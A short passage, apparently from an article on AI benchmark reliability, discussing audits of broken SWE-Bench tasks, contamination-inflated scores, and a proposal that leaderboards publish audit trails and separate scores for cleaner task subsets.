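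Audits are expensive, but AI can now do part of the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other testers can't simply leave out the broken ones.

Testers can also publish the conclusion they want readers to draw from a score. For SWE-bench Verified, the conclusion might be that a system can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects well enough to pass the projects' own tests. A manager whose company has private code and vague bug reports could then see that the score is only weak evidence of how the system would perform there. Publishing the conclusion wouldn't correct a score raised by contamination, but it would make an exaggerated claim easier to spot.

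Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Testers would publish their audit findings, any grading requirements missing from the task descriptions, and how they checked for leaks. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark they know is cleaner. If two systems ranked in the opposite order on that part, a buyer would know not to rely on the main ranking.
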